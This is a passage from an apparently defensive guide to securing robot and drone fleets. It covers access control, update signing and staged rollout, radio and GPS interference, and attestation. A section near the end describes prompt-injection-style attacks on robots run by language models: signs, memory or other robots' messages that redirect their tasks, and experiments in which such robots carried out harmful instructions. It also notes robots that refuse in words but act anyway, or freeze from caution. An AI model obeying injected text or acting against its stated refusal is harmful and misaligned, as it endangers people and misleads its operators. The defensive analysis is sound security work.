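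An intruder who can list machines knows what there is to attack and where it is. Makris mapped about 5,400 Yarbo robots in the United States and Europe and found 12 within three kilometres of a major power plant. Even if he could not have moved any of them, the map would have been useful to a foreign intelligence service.

A good server shows each account only the machines it has permission to see, and knowing a machine's serial number gives no access to it. A serial number should only identify a machine, because owners and repair staff can read it and pass it on, as Hollister's colleague did with his.

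Some staff need to see the whole fleet, such as the maintenance planner at the invented delivery company, who has to know the battery level of all 500 robots. The planner's account doesn't need access to the cameras or the ability to move the robots, so the security lead should ask which accounts can list every machine and what else those accounts can do. Limiting accounts this way takes little programming, but support staff can no longer access any customer's robot as soon as the customer calls. Yarbo told Hollister that it was building an approval step in its app so that owners could permit remote diagnosis, see a history of it and withdraw permission.

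### Does anyone notice unusual volumes?

A Romo sends a message about every three seconds, so the owner of one machine could expect about 180 messages in nine minutes. In that time, Azdoufal's laptop collected more than 500 times as many, from 24 countries, and The Verge doesn't report that DJI cut him off while he was collecting them. Pudu's server would accept a single request covering 20,000 shops and did not limit how often anyone could send requests.

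A good safeguard combines access limits with alarms. If a household account tries to reach ten machines in an hour, the server suspends it and alerts a person to investigate. Company accounts need limits that suit each job. An engineer's account that starts collecting camera pictures from all 500 robots at three in the morning should set off the alarm immediately. If the company then cuts off the account within ten minutes, the exposure is about 83 machine-hours, compared with 3,000 for the six-hour intrusion into the supervisor's account.

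The alarm is useful only if somebody is on call to answer it, and overnight staffing is probably the largest cost. Legitimate work will also exceed the limits. A software update has to reach every machine, and a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights may bring each operator several times the usual number of requests. Unless the company plans for both, the limits will shut out its own staff when it needs them most. An intruder who looks at only three machines a day will stay under any sensible limit, so this check can't replace the check on ownership.

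The records the alarm relies on are also useful after an intrusion, because the company can use them to identify which machines the intruder reached and warn their owners. Without these records, it can only warn every owner or none.

### Can an outsider report a fault?

BobDaHacker tried to reach Pudu through its sales staff. Makris couldn't find a security contact at Yarbo, and customer support assured him that the remote access was a safe feature. A good reporting route is a public page with an address that reaches the security team. The page should also say how soon the company will reply, when it expects to have a fix, and that it won't sue researchers who keep to the stated rules. Pudu and Yarbo both began creating such a route after the publicity.

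The reporting address costs almost nothing, but people have to read the reports and act on them. DJI, one of the world's largest drone makers, says more than 300 researchers have sent it reports in nearly a decade, or roughly 30 a year, so a delivery company with 500 robots should expect far fewer. Rewards are optional. DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000 for one discovery, without saying which. Hiring testers is a bigger commitment. According to a DJI press release of June 2026, the American firm OnDefend spent five months testing two of DJI's drone models. A fleet company that relies on other companies' robots can ask the suppliers for the results of such tests, but it still needs an address for reports of faults in its own server.

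Researchers do not always wait for a company to fix a flaw before publishing it. DJI already had a bug bounty programme, but Azdoufal posted his findings online as he made them, arguing that following the rules would have left the flaw open for much longer. Makris published the Yarbo flaws before the company had fixed them because he thought it would act only under public pressure. Early publication warns owners, but it also helps criminals find flaws while the machines are still exposed.

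Reporting a security flaw privately can get it fixed. According to Vanian (2018), the security firm Check Point reported a serious flaw to DJI in 2018 and declined a reward, and DJI fixed it before Check Point published anything. Cases like this attract less attention, so the well-known cases probably make companies look less responsive than they usually are.

Buyers also need a way to receive reports of security flaws. Pudu answered only after the researcher had written to its customers. Makris said the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Unitree robot dog, ignored his attempts to warn them. A city or restaurant chain that runs robots should have a named person who reads such messages and knows whom to call at the maker. Before the buyer signs a contract, that person can test the maker's response time by sending a question to its security address.

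## Checking software updates and suppliers

Yarbo and Unitree could repair their robots only by sending new software to customers around the world. A company that runs its own fleet also relies on software updates to fix faults, load new maps and adapt its machines to new road rules.

Software updates are also the most powerful way to control the machines, because whoever can replace a machine's software can remove its limits. A robotaxi rejects bad advice from a remote assistant because its programmers told it to, and an update could remove that instruction. The same update usually goes to every machine, and the machines install it without anyone checking it first. Security specialists use the term "supply-chain compromise" for harm that comes through a trusted supplier's software or parts.

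### The false update at Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a company based near Munich, makes reconnaissance drones for the armed forces of Germany, Ukraine and other countries. It discovered an intrusion in its internal network in late October 2026 and announced it on 12 November. The Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение gives the fullest account of the company's statement in *Виробник дронів Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки на сервер оновлень ПЗ QBase* (2026). The company said that hostile parties had attacked it deliberately, that its security staff had contained the threat with help from German authorities, and that its drones were safe to use.

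The magazine also cites a Financial Times report that the intruders got into the server that distributes Qbase updates and sent out a malicious one. Qbase is ground software that crews use to plan missions for the Vector drone, which the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, calls Falke.

Reports differ on how far the attack got. According to WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026), which draws on Der Spiegel, the false update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, where a check exposed it, and it never reached the drones. This is the most specific account available and fits the company's statement. Several other outlets repeat it, but they also rely on Der Spiegel, so they add little confirmation. The headline of Udinmwen's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* (2026) calls the attack a failure. That is fair if the drones were the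 target, but the intruders did get a malicious file onto military servers.

The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution. *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) reported the grounding on 16 November, but according to Компьютерное Обозрение, Reuters had reported three days earlier that the German drones were flying again and that no other customer had stopped using theirs. The German defence ministry would not confirm any of this, saying that for security reasons it does not discuss the use or readiness of military equipment (Jyllands-Posten, *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør*, 2026).

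The attack grounded a whole national fleet, although no one has reported that it reached any of the drones. WinFuture says Quantum Systems missed a military exercise because of the grounding. After a false update, a fleet company would also have to decide whether to ground its machines, and it could decide faster with a reliable record of which software each machine and ground computer is running.

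Public reports do not explain how the intruders got in, how long the false update was available, how many customers received it, what it would have done, whether it ran on any of their servers, or how the check that exposed it worked. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, although Germany's domestic intelligence service had warned in July that companies supporting Ukraine faced a growing risk of Russian sabotage and spying. That service, military counter-intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency are involved in the inquiry, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026) reports that a public prosecutor has opened an investigation.

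Компьютерное Обозрение argues that an intruder in one maker's update channel could in theory disable whole fleets in several NATO countries at once. It is right about the channel's reach, but the Quantum Systems case doesn't demonstrate it. Qbase is planning software, and a person or system on the customers' side stood between the update server and the drones. Many civilian machines have no such intermediate step because they fetch updates straight from the maker.

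### An accident with the same reach

An update can do great damage even if no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file for Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The file crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected version. Technicians had to repair them by hand. If the same thing happened to 3,000 delivery robots and each repair took half an hour, the repairs would take 1,500 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten technicians working 40 hours a week.

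A robot can avoid most of this by keeping a copy of its previous software when it installs a new version. If the new version doesn't start properly, or can't reach the central server within a few minutes, the robot restarts with the old one. It should also install updates only when parked, so that a failed installation doesn't strand it in the middle of a crossing.

CrowdStrike already let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program itself, but the faulty file was one of the small, frequent data updates that went to everybody at once. Fleets also use data files, such as maps, speed limits and the boundaries of areas that machines must avoid. A company that tests each software release for a week but sends a new map to all its vehicles at once is exposed to the same kind of failure.

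### What a signature proves

A signature lets a machine check where an update came from. The supplier runs the finished file through a calculation that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters any part of the file. It then uses a secret number, its private key, to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and sends the signature with the file. Each machine already holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The machine calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that fingerprint. If they don't match, the machine should discard the file.

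A valid signature proves only that someone able to use the private key signed this exact file, not that the file is harmless, that it works, or that the signer had permission. CrowdStrike's faulty file came from CrowdStrike, so even a perfect check of its origin would have let it through.

The same limit applies when an intruder breaks into the supplier's own systems. According to SWP (2025), a Berlin research institute for foreign and security policy, Russian spies wanted data from the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency was well protected, so between 2019 and 2020 they broke into SolarWinds, a company whose software the agency used, and sent the agency malware inside an update. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine signature because the spies had inserted their code before the company signed it.

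How much a signature helps therefore depends on where the intruder gets in.

| What the intruder controls | Does a signature check stop a false update? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The server that distributes updates | Yes, if the intruder can't also use the signing key | Refusing unsigned files without exception |
| The fleet company's server, which passes updates on | Yes, if each machine checks the supplier's signature itself | Alerts when a machine refuses a file |
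| The signing key | No | Several keys, held by different people |
| The system where the supplier assembles its software | No | Assembling each release on two separate systems and comparing the results |

According to the reports on Quantum Systems, the malware was on the distribution server. If the intruders got no further, a signature check on each customer's server would have rejected the false update automatically. But the reports don't establish whether Qbase updates were signed, or whether the false one had a valid signature.

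An assessor can test a machine's signature check without understanding the mathematics. The supplier can take a genuine update, change one character, and offer it to a test machine while the assessor watches. The machine should refuse the update and report the refusal. The assessor can then ask the supplier to repeat the test with an old, correctly signed release that contains a fault the supplier has since fixed. A machine that accepts this release would let an intruder bring the fault back. A machine should accept an old release only to recover safely from a failed installation, and then only the version it was running just before.

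### Separating the keys

Signing updates loses much of its benefit if a supplier keeps its only signing key on the server that sends them out, because one break-in gives an intruder both the key and the server. Uptane, an open design for updating cars that American university researchers developed with the car industry, addresses this by requiring two kinds of approval.

An Uptane system has two parts. One holds the approved software, which the supplier signs with keys kept offline, for example on a device in a safe. The other selects the files each car should install, and its key has to stay online because this part responds to cars at all hours. A car installs a file only if it matches the records from both parts. An intruder who takes over the online part can't introduce their own software, although they could withhold updates or choose an unsuitable combination of genuine files. Someone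 who steals an offline key still has to get past the online part.

Uptane also has a top-level key used to specify which other keys are valid. If somebody steals one of those other keys, the supplier can replace it remotely without recalling the cars. The supplier can require several people to sign for the most sensitive keys, so that bribing or tricking one employee is not enough to misuse them.

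The main drawbacks of keeping the signing key offline are delay and inconvenience. When a serious fault is found on a Saturday night, somebody has to fetch the key, and if the rules require two signatures, two people have to be reachable. Small suppliers may find this hard to staff and will be tempted to leave the key plugged in temporarily, so it is worth asking to see where they keep it.

A fleet company that buys its machines can't redesign the maker's system, but it can ask for machines that accept an update only after both companies have signed it. The vehicle itself would then check for the buyer's approval, as Ruter's tests in Oslo suggested it needs to, and the maker's standing access would become closer to a right to propose changes. The fleet company would have to protect its own signing key, and its machines would go without security fixes if it lost the key or took two weeks over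 each approval.

None of this stops an attack like the one on SolarWinds. If the malicious code is already in the file when it reaches the people who hold the signing keys, both companies will sign it without knowing it is there.

### Thirty machines first

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. Suppose a company with 3,000 machines sends an update to 30 of them (1%) and waits 24 hours. If nothing goes wrong, it extends the update to a total of 300 machines (10%) and waits another 48 hours before updating the remaining 2,700. A fault that takes longer to appear can reach more machines.

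| Time from first installation until the fault shows | Machines running the faulty software |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | 30 |
| 24 to 72 hours | 300 |
| More than 72 hours | 3,000 |

The table assumes that the company notices the fault as soon as it shows and stops the release immediately. Releasing the update in stages also reduces the machine-hours of exposure. If a fault shows after 36 hours, 30 machines have had it for 36 hours and another 270 for 12 hours, a total of 4,320 machine-hours. Sending the update to every machine at once would have made the total 108,000.

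Thirty machines are too few to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in a hundred during the waiting time, the chance that none of the first 30 shows it is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74%. For 300 machines, the chance is about 5%. The second step therefore catches most of the faults that the first misses, and a company that goes straight from 1% of its machines to all of them loses much of the protection. The first group should also include every model and every city, because a test on 30 robots from one flat, dry district reveals little about how an update performs on hills or in snow.

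Before an update is installed, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. Signs of a fault include machines that stop reporting, more requests for help, more emergency stops, and connections to addresses the machines have never contacted before. The company should compare the updated machines with the others over the same hours, because a citywide power cut would increase requests from both groups.

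The waiting times don't catch harm that stays hidden for longer than they last. According to FireEye, the security company that discovered it, the malware in the SolarWinds update lay dormant for up to two weeks, long enough to outlast the 72 hours in this example. Malware can also wait for a date or a command. Two waits of three weeks each would have covered the SolarWinds delay, but every ordinary security fix would then take six weeks to reach the whole fleet. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the weakness was, and AI agents have made them quicker at finding machines that still have it.

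For urgent fixes, the company can shorten the waits without dropping the first step. With waits of one hour and four hours, the whole fleet has the fix after five hours, and a fault that appears within the first hour still affects only 30 machines. Two people should have to approve shorter waits, because otherwise an intruder with access to the release system could mark a malicious update as urgent.

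Whoever controls the update server should also not be able to change the schedule. If the same server holds the file and decides when each machine gets it, an intruder there can skip all the steps. To prevent this, a fleet company can receive updates on its own server, try them on a few isolated machines, and run its own schedule from there. The customer-side check in the Quantum Systems case was a barrier of this kind, whatever its exact form.

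Buyers should also ask which step of the rollout their robots belong to. If a maker with 100,000 robots in service sends an update to 1% of them first, the first group is 1,000 robots. The invented delivery company from the earlier examples has 500, so all of its robots could be in that group.

### Knowing what the software contains

Most of the software in a delivery robot comes from outside the company that makes it. The maker will have used free components from the internet, a navigation package from one firm, a camera driver from another and perhaps a remote-driving program from a third. Each of these may contain components of its own. When someone discovers a weakness in any of them, the fleet company needs to know which of its machines are affected.

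A component list, or software bill of materials, records every component in a release with its version and author. In December 2021 researchers revealed a severe weakness in Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep logs. It was in so many products that organisations spent weeks finding out where they had it. With up-to-date component lists, a security lead could have searched for the name and got a first answer within minutes. The supplier may be legally required to provide the fix, but the fleet company can meanwhile disconnect the affected machines or restrict what they can connect to.

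The list has to change with every release, or it will describe software that the machines no longer run. A supplier that produces it by hand will probably miss the components inside other components, so it is better to generate it automatically when assembling the software. A component list also does not show whether a component is any good. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds malware, which the spies had hidden inside SolarWinds' own product.

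A component list may also leave out services that run outside the machine, such as the update platform for Yutong's buses. The fleet company should ask each supplier which outside services can send anything to a machine, and add those services to its inventory.

Attackers also pretend to be suppliers. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) describes a group called GhostShell, which has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence networks. Its main targets are defence and procurement bodies, whose staff expect to hear from drone makers. Signature checks on the machines don't help if an employee opens a false supplier's attachment on an office computer that can reach the central server. A fleet company can make such messages easier to spot by agreeing with each supplier that updates will arrive only through the signed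 route, never by email or on a visiting engineer's memory stick. Staff who are offered an update any other way should ring the supplier on a number they already had.

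## Checking the links to and between the machines

A robot that rejects every unsigned update may still act on an unsigned command to drive forward. Commands, requests for help, camera images and warnings from other machines travel over links that the fleet company often doesn't own. For each link, a security lead needs to know what happens if it fails, what an outsider could learn by listening in, and what the machines would do if an outsider sent them false messages.

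Radio links can fail when an attacker jams or spoofs them. Jamming drowns out a signal so that a machine can't receive it, and spoofing sends a false signal that the machine accepts as real.

| Link | If it stops working | If a stranger listens | If a stranger sends false messages | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Machines near the interference lose their operator | Commands and pictures, if unencrypted | The stranger may move the machine | Encryption, proof of the sender, a second link |
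| Mobile network | Machines across a district lose the central server | Usually only the timing and volume of messages | Little, if machine and server verify each other | A second network company |
| Satellite | The whole fleet may lose contact at once | As for mobile networks | As for mobile networks | A link of a different kind |
| Positioning signals | The machine loses track of where it is | Nothing, since the signals are public | The machine goes to the wrong place and reports the right one | Cameras, motion sensors, signals with proof of origin |
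| Messages among machines | Machines lose warnings and shared plans | The positions and plans of the fleet | One machine misleads many | Proof of the sender, independent confirmation |

### Direct radio

Drones and small robots often connect directly to a nearby control station over Wi-Fi or another short-range radio. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone interferes with such a link. In their laboratory at Texas A&M University, a small wheeled robot followed an oval path while a command station sent it speeds and directions 50 times a second.

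When the team cut the connection, the robot left its path. When they overloaded the connection instead, the share of lost messages rose from less than 0.1% to between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the messages arrived at much less regular intervals. As a result, the robot steered late and turned too wide. Another kind of overload made it stop repeatedly.

The team also replaced the station's commands with false ones. By default, the robot's messaging software neither encrypted the commands nor checked who had sent them. The usual measures of connection health, such as delays and lost messages, hardly changed during this test, so a technician watching only those would have seen nothing wrong.

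These failures affect remotely driven machines most, because every command matters. A machine that steers itself and needs advice only occasionally can lose a few messages without harm, provided its fallback behaviour is safe when the link fails completely.

Encryption keeps strangers from reading messages, and verifying the sender lets a machine reject false ones. Both depend on correct setup. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots directed by large AI models, cites work on ROS 2, the widely used robot software in the Texas tests. That work found that badly stored keys and wrong settings can leave robots exposed even when the software's security features are on. Neither measure helps against jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

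### Mobile networks

Robotaxis and pavement robots mostly rely on the mobile phone network, which extends their range but makes them dependent on masts shared with other users. A power cut, a crowded stadium or a failure inside the phone company can cut off all the machines in a district. Encryption between the machine and the central server hides the content of messages from the phone company, but the company can still tell roughly where each SIM card is. A sudden rise in data traffic may also reveal that a robot has started sending video to an operator.

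Interference aimed at somebody else can have the same effect. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) quotes Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, on conditions near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. He said interference has degraded mobile service there and rises noticeably during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. In Klaipėda, a port city 50 kilometres from the border, online bus timetables stop working during these spikes because they track the buses by GPS.

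A driverless fleet in Klaipėda could lose its map position and part of its connection to the central server at the same moment. The city's buses have drivers, who would presumably still know where they were.

The obvious remedy is a second SIM card from another phone company. If each card costs $10 a month, the invented delivery company would pay $60,000 a year for its 500 robots. Before paying, it should check whether the two phone companies share masts, as they do in many places.

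### One satellite network and two dozen boats

Boats, farm machines and long-distance drones often work beyond the reach of mobile masts. In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off the coast of California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. Two dozen boats drifted without contact, and the tests stopped for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents.

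Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing a few to an attack or a fault would do little harm. The large number of satellites did not help when the whole service failed, and the boats' operators had no working alternative.

According to the documents, Starlink also struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once during tests with boats and flying drones in April 2025. The Navy's safety report also criticised radios and a network system from two other suppliers. The documents describe connection losses in another series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, and the cause was not immediately clear.

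The April problem would not have shown up in a test of one boat. A company with 500 robots should therefore test its links with as many machines sending video at once as it expects on its worst day, for example after a power cut that leaves robots all over the city needing help.

Relying on one network also gives its owner power over the fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory. A fleet company's inventory should therefore list its network supplier as able to stop the machines, at least indirectly.

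Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. His argument is convincing for boats, which can wait an hour in calm water, but a delivery drone in the air or a robot stopped on a tram line can't wait that long.

The value of a second network depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.1% of 0.1% of the year, or about 32 seconds. If one power supply feeds both, they may go down together for most of the nine hours. Near Kaliningrad, a fleet that used GPS and mobile-based positioning to back each other up could lose both to the same interference. The simplest test is to switch off one link to a few parked machines and see whether the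 other takes over.

### Drones over the Baltic states

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. The ordinary civilian signal also carries no proof of its origin.

Kuliesius said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026, and that they could falsify GPS up to 450 kilometres away. He did not explain how anyone had measured the range. Spoofing signals travel in nearly straight lines, so high-flying aircraft will receive them much further away than a robot on a pavement would. Russia has often denied accusations of electronic interference.

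In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones on their way to Russian targets near the Baltic Sea repeatedly strayed into NATO countries. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia on 25 March. Another exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia on 7 May, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter on NATO patrol destroyed one over Estonia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that this was the first time an allied jet had destroyed a suspected Ukrainian drone. On 20 May, Lithuania's parliament went into its shelter and the airport in Vilnius closed because a drone was approaching.

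Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported at least four drones in Baltic airspace on one night in November and an alert in Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. By early December, Estonia had counted 39 drone entries into its airspace on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

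### What governments stated about the drones

Ukraine's account became firmer over the spring. In March its foreign ministry apologised and attributed the diversions "in some cases" to Russian electronic warfare (European Pravda, *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states’ airspace*, 2026). Three days after the Latvian explosion, the foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones. His ministry's spokesman said Ukraine had intelligence to support this. But in late May a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that a "serious" investigation into how Russia was doing it was still under way (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026).

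Lithuania's foreign minister also called the redirection deliberate, according to Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. His Estonian counterpart agreed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says*. Estonian defence ministers have been more cautious. Hanno Pevkur said in May that the drone shot down over Estonia was "most likely" Ukrainian, that jamming had diverted it, and that nobody had aimed it at Estonia, according to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*. In December his successor, Martin Herem, said possible causes included Russian air defences and human or technical errors in setting routes. He had no confirmed explanation for one drone that had crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia.

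Russia suggested that the Baltic states were letting Ukraine use their airspace, which the Baltic states and Ukraine deny. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters instead that Ukraine deliberately flew close to the border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory, but Ukraine denied this too.

### What analysts infer

Analysts are more doubtful that Russia chose where the drones went. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States*, written by lawyers, points out that spoofing can sometimes send a drone to chosen coordinates, whereas jamming only removes the signal, so it gives less control over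 the result. The article leaves open whether Russia intended the diversions.

They also suggest that, without any false signal, a drone that had lost contact might have continued under its own AI targeting and mistaken the Latvian oil terminal for a similar Russian one. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports the same idea from Latvian officials, who had no direct confirmation of why two drones crashed in almost the same place. But Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* that the two drones investigators had examined were not autonomous, though the details are classified. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting, found no definitive evidence for any of the explanations.

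There is good evidence of heavy interference in the region, since it also disrupts phones and bus timetables, and it probably explains many of the diversions. No government has published evidence, such as a drone's flight records, that somebody chose a destination inside NATO. Herem noted that Ukraine had used thousands of drones near Estonia while 39 entered Estonian airspace. He took this as a sign that Ukraine was not using the route on purpose, but such a small share also fits accidental errors better than routine steering by Russia. However, a government that wanted only to unsettle its neighbours wouldn't need many drones, so the small share doesn't rule out deliberate steering.

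### What a positioning check can do

Interference causes a fleet company the same problem whether it is aimed at the company's machines or at somebody else's. A jammed machine can report that it has no position, but a spoofed one may calculate that it is on its planned route and report this to the central server, so the operator's map shows it in the right place.

The machine therefore needs a second way to estimate its position. A pavement robot can count the turns of its wheels and compare camera pictures with a stored map, while a drone can use motion sensors to estimate how far and in which direction it has flown. If this second estimate differs from the satellite position by more than a set amount, the machine should stop using the satellite signal and request help from the operator.

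Motion estimates get less accurate with distance. If the error is 1% of the distance travelled, a pavement robot is off by 5 metres after half a kilometre, which could put it in the road, and a drone is off by 8 kilometres after 800 kilometres. Livingstone reports that Ukraine's long-range drones are the most exposed to spoofing. A check for sudden jumps also misses a false signal that shifts the position gradually.

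Since 2025, some receivers have been able to check that navigation data came from the European Union's Galileo satellites. Others already in service lack this feature, and the check can't restore a jammed signal. A buyer should ask which positioning signals a machine uses, which of them it verifies, and how far it can travel safely without any of them.

### When one robot's report reaches the others

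Machines also share information about their surroundings, either directly or through the central server. Suppose an intruder takes over one of the delivery company's 500 robots and makes it report that a bridge is closed. The server adds the closure to the shared map, and the planning software sends 40 other robots down the next street, where they crowd the pavement and report delays. An operator sees dozens of accurate reports of trouble in the area, which seem to support the false one.

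The intruder needed control of only one robot, but the report affected 41. A compromised machine can therefore affect every machine that acts on its messages. Liu and colleagues recommend that a machine receiving a claim check who made it, whether the sender is authorized to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A delivery robot might be authorized to report an obstacle in front of it, but not to close a bridge for the whole fleet.

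A vote among robots is one form of independent evidence. To outvote *f* false reports, a server needs at least *f* + 1 true ones, or 2*f* + 1 reports in total. Three reports are enough if one robot is lying, and five if two are. Robots that have to agree among themselves, without a trusted server to count votes, generally need a larger group, with at least 3*f* + 1 members if they can't sign their messages. Voting also takes time, and a street may have only one robot in it. If three robots use the same GPS signal, a spoofer can mislead all three, and the vote will confirm the error.

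Liu and colleagues collected research on problems like these up to 15 August 2026. They found 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and counted how many dealt with each place where an intruder could get in.

| Where the intruder gets in | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Robot messaging software, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Stored memory and other background text | 2 | 2 |
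| The step where a decision becomes an action | 29 | 46 |

The survey describes the first two rows as the least developed areas of defence. The counts show what researchers have studied, and the survey warns against using them to estimate how often attacks happen. They still suggest that a buyer will find fewer tested products for protecting links than for checking a robot's movements.

About three quarters of the defence records cover the step where a decision becomes an action, often by stopping a movement that would break a safety rule. Such a check would stop a robot about to hit a pedestrian, but it would not detect that the bridge is open, because every movement on the detour is safe.

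### Robots that act on words

Conventional robots take instructions in fixed formats, so they don't treat a sentence on a wall as an instruction. Companies are now putting foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data, into robots so that people can instruct them in ordinary language. The model may then receive input from the owner, a street sign, a web page, its own memory and another robot, all as text. Liu and colleagues argue that such information can gain authority over a robot's physical actions. An intruder who can change something the model relies on may not need to break into the motors.

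The cause is an authorisation failure, much like the one on DJI's server. Even if a robot's camera reads a sign perfectly and the sign contains nothing harmful, the robot should not let it change the task, so filtering out dangerous phrases is not enough. Liu and colleagues want each piece of information to arrive with a record of its source, its age and the actions it may influence. A robot could then let its owner set a destination, but respond to another robot's words only by taking a closer look.

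False information can also last longer in these robots. If the false bridge closure goes into a robot's long-term memory, the model may retrieve it as experience weeks after the intruder has lost access. Deleting the report from the shared map would not remove it from the robot's memory, so the company needs to be able to find and delete everything that came from a compromised machine.

Information from outside services carries a similar risk. *SoK*, a review of 96 papers by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an intruder who controls a cloud service. The intruder could alter the information a model receives, and so change what the robot does, without touching the robot. The review also cites experiments in which researchers got robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree robot dog and a wheeled Clearpath vehicle, to carry out harmful instructions. According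 to the survey by Liu and colleagues, those experiments covered both simulated and real robots.

Conversation alone is a poor test of such a robot. Some models refuse a harmful request in words while the robot carries it out. A model may also agree to something the robot can't do, whether because it can't reach the target, lacks the ability, or is stopped by its collision limits. Liu and colleagues conclude that counting every agreement as a successful attack overestimates the physical risk. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, add that even a sensible plan can be unsafe, since words leave out friction, force and timing. Small perception errors can also grow as each movement changes what the robot sees next.

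Strict safety rules create a weakness. In some studies surveyed by Liu and colleagues, input that triggered robots' caution made them freeze or refuse repeatedly. For a fleet, this would be a loss of availability, with machines stopped in the street even though all their parts work.

A separate program can check each plan before the robot acts on it. This helps only if the checker has different weaknesses from the planner. If both use the same model and the same false map, they will probably make the same mistake. Slow checkers can't keep up with fast movements, and cautious ones cause needless stops. A buyer can ask the supplier to show, on a test robot, that printed notices and messages from other robots can't change its task without approval.

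### Attestation

A server that has verified which machine sent a report still has to check whether that machine is running the right software. Attestation is a machine's cryptographic proof that it is the expected device running the expected software. It usually relies on a security chip that holds a secret key and never releases it.

As the machine starts, the chip records fingerprints of the software that loads. The server then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The server checks the signature against its list of registered machines and the fingerprints against its list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an earlier answer. If either check fails, the server refuses the connection.

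Gonzales and colleagues fitted their laboratory robot with such a chip, and the check added 314 milliseconds at start-up, a short delay for a robot that starts once a day. Keeping the lists correct is likely to be a bigger burden. If the company releases an update without adding its fingerprint, the server will lock out every updated machine, and robots the company has sold will keep passing the check until the company removes them from the list.

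A start-up check also can't detect an intrusion that happens an hour later. The company can repeat the check during the day, though this adds some network traffic and interrupts some work. Approved software may still contain a fault, and a stolen robot can still pass the check.

### Proof for each message

Attestation establishes which machine has connected, but each later message needs its own proof. Usually, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a running count, then attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The count lets the receiver detect an old command that somebody has recorded and sent again.

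Gonzales and colleagues did not use this method for commands because they considered the added computing and message size too much for small robots under constant remote control. They reported no measurements of either. The objection is weak for a machine that receives occasional advice, since the calculation typically takes well under a millisecond, far less time than the signal takes to arrive.

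Another option is to vary the intervals between commands in a known statistical pattern. An intruder who intercepts the commands and passes on altered ones disturbs the pattern, and the robot can detect this over about five seconds. In tests, this check caught all 20 attacks and correctly passed 19 of 20 normal runs. A separate check for devices posing as someone else on the network caught all 10 attempts.

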